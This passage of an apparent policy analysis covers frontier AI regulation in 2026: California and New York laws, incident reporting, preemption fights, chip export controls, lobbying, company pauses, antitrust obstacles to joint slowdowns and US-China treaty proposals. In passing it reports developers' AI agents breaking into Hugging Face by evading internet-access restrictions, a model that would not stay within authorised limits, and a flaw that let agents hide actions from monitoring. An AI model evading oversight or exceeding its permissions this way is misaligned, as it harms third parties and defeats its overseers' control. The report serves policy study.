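The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of that spending. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity, which may matter more to a company than the fine.

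### What companies have to report

Neither state's reporting rule would clearly have covered the break-ins by developers' own agents in 2026. Both states define a critical safety incident in one of four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and a person is injured or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
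- a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-ins injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack under the last definition, because the agents got around restrictions on internet access, but a lawyer could argue otherwise. New York's 72-hour limit would therefore probably not have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach. Lawmakers who want to hear about near misses will have to lower the threshold for what counts as an incident, as well as shorten the deadline.

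The public will also learn little from the reports companies do make. California and New York keep them confidential and publish only anonymized annual summaries. California's first is due in January 2027 and New York's in 2028. With so few companies, readers might guess which one a summary describes, so officials may have to leave out the most useful details.

Outsiders can learn more from the safety frameworks, which companies must publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's rules mostly require disclosure to regulators instead. In both states, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes its promises legally binding, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, or to word its promises too vaguely for anyone to prove it broke them. A company can also weaken its framework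 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

It is too early to say how well these laws work. New York has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but the state can't enforce the law until January. In Europe, Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow a code of practice for complying with the AI Act, but considers the code vulnerable to political pressure because the code itself isn't binding.

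### Attempts to replace the state laws

The Trump administration opposes such laws at the state level. Its legislative plan, published in March 2026, said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The plan would end states' power over the few companies that build AI, while leaving them much of their power over the many businesses that use it.

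So far, the state laws on frontier developers have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. By contrast, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered the use of AI, with a weaker version that mainly requires notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

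Congress could override the states. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading bill to do so, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and as introduced it would bar states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan now proposes to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

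Technology companies say fifty sets of state rules would slow them down. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its economist estimated that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

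The argument is weaker for frontier developers than for AI businesses in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical safety frameworks and model reports. A developer covered by both laws mainly has to do two additional things: register in New York and meet the shorter reporting deadline. The audits in Illinois would cost more, but one careful audit could serve several states if they agreed to accept it.

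The administration relies on voluntary promises from frontier developers. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the companies' executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. With only six companies involved, the parties could agree on a text quickly, but the accord can't be enforced in court and, unlike the state laws, doesn't penalise a company that breaks its promises.

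### Chip export controls

Export controls apply to the companies that make AI chips and the machines that print them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Their main purpose is to preserve an American lead. That lead could reduce the risk of accidents if the leading developers used the extra time to be careful, but the controls don't require them to.

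Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to send its most advanced machines to China. Each one weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs specialist engineers to keep it running, so it would be very hard to smuggle. Chips are small enough to carry in a suitcase. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. When estimates are this uncertain, officials can't know whether enforcement is improving.

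Unlike petrol, which has to be in the car, a chip can be used from another country. Chinese companies could therefore rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the US Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule to address this loophole until 16 November 2026. Before then, the controls had in effect regulated where the chips were more than who used them. Nvidia has since said that it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, which helps to prevent smuggling but not renting.

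The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to police a supplier's large customers. Megaspeed bought many chips from Nvidia and was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026.

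The government has also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. If the other approved chips were similar, the total would exceed the 620,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. But the government can still undo the effect of years of controls by approving this many chips in a few months.

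The evidence on whether the controls have worked is mixed. Epoch estimates that China has received only about 10 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022. Some Chinese developers have reportedly delayed models for lack of chips, yet the best Chinese open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind. The controls may well have kept the gap from closing, but nobody has a good estimate of how large it would have been without them. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which would reduce US control over the supply in future.

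Bills before Congress would go further. Under one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, Chinese companies could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. A permanent ban would be harder for a president to trade away, but officials would still have to find out who was renting the chips.

### Who lobbied, and what they gained

Olson's theory predicts that a few companies facing large costs will organise better than a public in which each person has a small stake. Lobbying spending fits this prediction. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier. That total covers every digital issue, so only part of it concerned frontier AI. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, also pressed successfully for weaker rules on general-purpose models.

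Leading the Future, a US political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Large technology companies have also lobbied Congress to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

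The American laws lost several of their stricter parts before they took effect.

| Law | In an earlier bill or version | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 let the state sue for damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care and caused a catastrophe | SB 53 has no such rule |
| California | SB 53 required audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| New York | Annual independent audits | No required audits |
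| New York | Penalties of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Olson would expect this pattern, but lobbying may not explain all of it. The California State Assembly had delayed the audits to 2030 because there were so few AI auditors. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the stricter version in December 2025 but had already agreed with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. She said the original version would impose broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also wanted to match California, which had already removed its audits.

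The theory is worse at explaining why the laws passed at all. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature, and they had far less money than the companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said that its supporters had defeated last-minute attempts by "AI oligarchs" to kill it. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it.

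AI developers disagree with one another about regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and has opposed Leading the Future. A few companies can easily pay for a campaign, but when they disagree they can fund opposing campaigns that partly cancel out.

Another reason may be that voting, unlike lobbying, takes almost no extra effort for people already at the polls. In an NBC exit poll after the November elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The question combined worries about AI and electricity bills, so the result doesn't show that voters want stricter rules for frontier models. Still, the incoming Democratic majority has promised investigations, and Trahan's revised bill would expand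 incident reporting.

Olson's prediction is perhaps most accurate for chips, where Nvidia has most of the market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the government allowed sales of the H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the 880,000 chips that officials approved would bring in $22 billion. Nvidia could therefore have paid for almost any lobbying campaign by itself and still profited, which makes the chip industry close to what Olson called a privileged group. Each citizen would bear only a tiny share of any harm from the sales.

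Large developers have also gained from the laws. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law affects them mainly by making their rivals do the same. OpenAI has also lobbied for parts of the FRONTIER Act, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X. A company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is right, because the rule hurts its rivals, or because it fears a stricter one, and its lobbying looks much the same in each case.

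### Do such rules entrench the largest companies?

Critics worry that regulation will protect the leading developers from competition, because many compliance costs are fixed. If a safety framework, its staff and its legal advice cost $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion.

Audits could create a more serious barrier. Amuse on X imagines a system in which only three firms are qualified to do inspections and an appointment takes nine months to get. A large developer could wait or pay to go first, but a new one might run out of money, so the shortage of auditors would have much the same effect as a ban.

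The usual reply is that these laws exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high company trigger reduces pressure towards concentration, and the FRONTIER Act goes further with several tiers. Developers in the middle tier would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would have licensed organisations judge whether their frameworks are adequate. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to check each year whether there are enough auditors.

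This answers most of the concern about start-ups. It doesn't help a company that has just crossed a threshold and must compete with others a hundred times its size. Increasing duties gradually would be fairer to that company than setting a single threshold at $500 million.

Having few developers to audit can also make auditors less independent. If an audit firm has five clients of equal size, it could lose a fifth of its revenue by offending one of them. The FRONTIER Act has rules on conflicts of interest, and Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, emphasises that the government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable. That threat would be more convincing if plenty of other auditors could take over. A regulator could also assign auditors to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

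Exempting small companies protects competition but reduces safety if a small company can build something dangerous. A high threshold for coverage would address fears that regulation entrenches large companies, but it may need to fall over time because capabilities spread quickly. SB 53 states that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

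Ball and Ramakrishnan say they don't have a very good answer for a world in which many companies behind the frontier have dangerous models. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, which would reach each new danger first, and heavy investment in society's defences. If the dangerous companies were still few enough to supervise, a second set of rules for companies might cover them. Otherwise, governments might turn to strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries.

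## Whether the few AI developers and states have restrained themselves together

The leading AI developers had voluntarily promised to do much of what California and New York now require by law. Their conduct from 2024 to 2026 is therefore an uncontrolled test of whether a few companies will hold back when each could go ahead. Governments faced a similar test with even fewer participants, since nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China.

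### From the Seoul commitments to Anthropic's policy of February 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the levels of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels. Four more companies signed later.

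By December 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with a published framework, and nobody could penalise the other eight for not publishing one. Each company also chose its own thresholds, and some made their promises depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

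Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had changed its policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It now lists the measures it will take alone separately from those it recommends to the whole industry.

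The race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts this behaviour, because a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. A company that promises to pause even when it has no lead would lose the race by keeping its promise, so it will be tempted to withdraw the promise when the time comes.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model also fits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post scathing about the company, reports that Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so. Anthropic therefore began to hold back its strongest model in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. Both decisions are consistent with a company that will be careful only when it is ahead. The same post reports that in June Anthropic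 offered to slow down further if every rival did the same.

### The pauses of July to December 2026

Developers slowed down several times after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Each decision in the table was one company's own.

| Company and action | Length | Cost to the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy (August) | Two weeks | Its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
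| Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks | Not stated | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| Meta delayed a Muse model (by September) | Not stated | Not stated | No known response |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | 6–11 days | A real competitive cost, by its own account | No known response |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Permanent | One planned release | Google announced Gemini 4 two days after the news |
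| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Perhaps half of a three-month lead | Google and OpenAI released new models that month |

OpenAI's September pause began with the incident on 20 September, or with the company's announcement by the 25th, and ended when it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November the company had released Astra 6.2, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, so it kept its competitive position despite shelving the earlier model.

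Most of these pauses came after something had gone wrong inside the company. A developer whose agents have just attacked strangers has selfish reasons to stop, such as fear of lawsuits, so its pause is weak evidence that it would cooperate with rivals. In August, the commentator Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do so.

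Anthropic's training delay in November is better evidence, because no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will postpone the training again if it isn't satisfied by January.

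The delay slowed the company by less than six weeks. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

### Calls to slow down, and the replies

In July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but they couldn't commit their employers to anything. Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar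 but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model would behave. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he expects researchers to learn far more from them. He thinks that if slowing down gave developers another year or two before models became critically capable, they could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

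His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the same access its employees have, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

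The companies were also talking in private. An OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the companies had discussed creating a new safety body. Two weeks later, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

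On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked Congress for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a dangerous model. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, so that people have time to study it first. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of this wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security research.

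Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman replied the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise these limits only after proving their safeguards work. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, also called for regulation, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. None of them announced a delay to match Anthropic's. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law.

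Rivals have thus matched promises that barely slow them down, such as admitting evaluators, but not the ones that would put them behind. Amodei thinks companies can still influence one another without an agreement. He asks people who take a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This could work where safety helps a company recruit. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice only to please Anthropic, and doubts that even the safest company is safe enough.

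### How one developer could check on another

OpenAI complained that it can't tell whether its rivals follow standards comparable to its own. Better verification could help a great deal if OpenAI would be careful as long as its rivals were, but not if it would race regardless.

Outsiders can currently verify very little. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. In the documents for its share sale, filed on 26 October, the company had already described a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Five weeks later it presented the delay as an example of responsibility. The author accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of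 the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

Evaluators inside a company could check such dates, and they may find problems that its staff have missed. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this.

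In November OpenAI proposed a way to compare developers by a number. It published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and asked others to do the same, as Mowshowitz reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the $N$ tokens that actually appeared the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

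Companies could agree to limit how quickly their models' perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. But the result depends on the text the companies choose for the test, and it doesn't measure abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Publishing the figures would also show each company how close its rivals were, which can make a race more dangerous.

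### Why competition law limits a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between American competitors that restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without considering whether it had benefits. Customers can sue for three times their losses. If five developers agreed to postpone their next models, and a court found that this had cost customers $1 billion, the developers could owe $3 billion.

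Good intentions do not excuse an agreement to restrict competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. It said that engineers who thought competition was too dangerous in their industry had to persuade Congress to limit it and could not make that decision themselves.

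Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of coordination between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment to clean car exhaust, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies that are free to discuss how fast to innovate may agree to delay safety improvements rather than dangerous technology.

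A developer can still slow down by itself, announce that it has done so, and join its rivals in asking for a law. Companies can also usually share information about security threats and agree on reasonable safety standards. This may be why cooperation in 2026 took the form of essays, evaluators and joint safety work rather than an agreement not to train new models before a set date. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

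In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways developers could pause together. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire a common auditor whose tests would trigger a pause, or obey a law that required one. Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law might be an obstacle. An agreement to pause would carry the greatest legal risk, and using a common auditor would not remove that risk if the developers had agreed among themselves to act on the test results.

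The government already has some ways to permit cooperation. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, though this doesn't stop customers from suing. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against such lawsuits, as the government did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also write an exemption for AI safety, preferably one that covered the timing of dangerous work but not prices.

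A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of coordinating with each other. It would also bind a company that preferred to free-ride.

### Talks between the United States and China

An American law would not bind developers in China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

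Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims requires either country to slow down. Both countries benefit from a warning about runaway agents, wherever the agents come from, so an incident channel is useful even if they trust each other little.

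Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. The newer promise covers more decisions but is less firm.

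It would also be harder to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is still involved, and a foreign government could not easily tell whether he had thought about them.

### An agency for AI, or a ban on the largest training runs

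Two proposals go much further than the talks, and both borrow from nuclear safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the existing network of government AI safety institutes into an International AI Agency. The agency would promote the benefits of AI and check that each member properly regulated its own developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed these checks could import the most advanced chips. MIRI's *Summary* condenses the other proposal, a draft treaty from November 2025.

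| | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First members | The United States and its allies | The United States and China |
| Main rule | Governments must supervise frontier training | Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Who needs watching | 5–10 companies and the chip supply | Everyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent |
| Penalty | No imports of advanced chips | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force |

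Belfield assumes in his plan that the number of parties will stay small. He expected frontier training to require so much computing that only 5 to 10 companies could do it. He also noted that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. For verification, he suggests a registry of chips, random audits, and coded challenges that an auditor sends to a chip. If the chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run.

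He acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if developers could spread training over many sites. The first has at least partly happened, since Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. The agency might still be able to watch the newest models, but not those with older capabilities. The threat to withhold chips would also have less effect on China as Huawei's chips improve.

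MIRI's plan starts from the opposite assumption, that dangerous training may eventually need little compute. It would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a sixth of that used for Kimi K2.5. Developers would have to report any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve it on site. Training that builds on an existing model could not exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP. Governments would move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored buildings and restrict research into more efficient training methods.

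A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would have 16 H100s and cost about $500,000. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach each limit in the following times.

| Limit | Compute | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reported training | $10^{22}$ FLOP | 18 days |
| Further training of an existing model | $10^{23}$ FLOP | 6 months |
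| Any training | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 5 years |

An unmonitored cluster would need five years to complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is long enough to make the highest limit meaningful. But if methods improved threefold a year, then after three years the same cluster could match the results of today's run in about ten weeks, which explains why MIRI also wants to restrict research. The limit on further training is more worrying, because someone who had downloaded a strong model before the treaty could exceed it in six months without using a monitored building.

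MIRI's proposed treaty needs the agreement of only two governments, but they would have to police every university laboratory with a reasonably large computing cluster. Inspections of this kind have proved difficult to carry out on farms. Research would be even harder to inspect, because a better algorithm can fit in an email. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and have both countries use their intelligence services to watch for violations.

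The treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, decides unanimously. It must approve the short-notice inspections that either side may request. If unanimity is also required when the inspectors want to visit one of the two, the suspected country can block the inspection. The other could then impose sanctions or leave the treaty after giving 12 months' notice. It would hardly want to respond to cheating by building the same dangerous AI itself, so MIRI allows for sanctions and, in an emergency, attacks on the facilities. But a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is not very credible.

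MIRI imagines governments adopting all of this in stages. They would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September resembles part of that second stage.

### The case against slowing down together

The Trump administration opposes international limits. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said it needed watching, according to VOA. His argument is strongest on China. American companies would obey a US limit on the pace of AI development, and their evaluators could show that they did. Nobody has a comparable way of checking Chinese developers, so a joint slowdown might slow only American companies.

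The American lead could disappear quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei himself writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a six-month lead if it delayed two successive generations of models by 90 days each. The United States would then have given up some of the economic and medical benefits of AI, and would face the same danger from a country it has less influence over.

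Amodei accepts much of this. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to improve the next generation, but not from using older models or doing safety research, so each wait should set the company back by less than the full 90 days. He also wants tighter controls on chips, which would slow China. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether they are right depends on how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from their own chips and methods, which export controls can't take away.

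A second objection concerns the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. According to Ya Libnan, he adds that the plan would be unworkable for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which addresses the concern about small models. But the rules could still burden a new company just reaching the frontier, and they could let officials decide which company may train. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei has written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling those officials.

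Other critics think the proposed slowdown is far too mild. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. A 60-day wait would help little if researchers needed years to learn how to control such models. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
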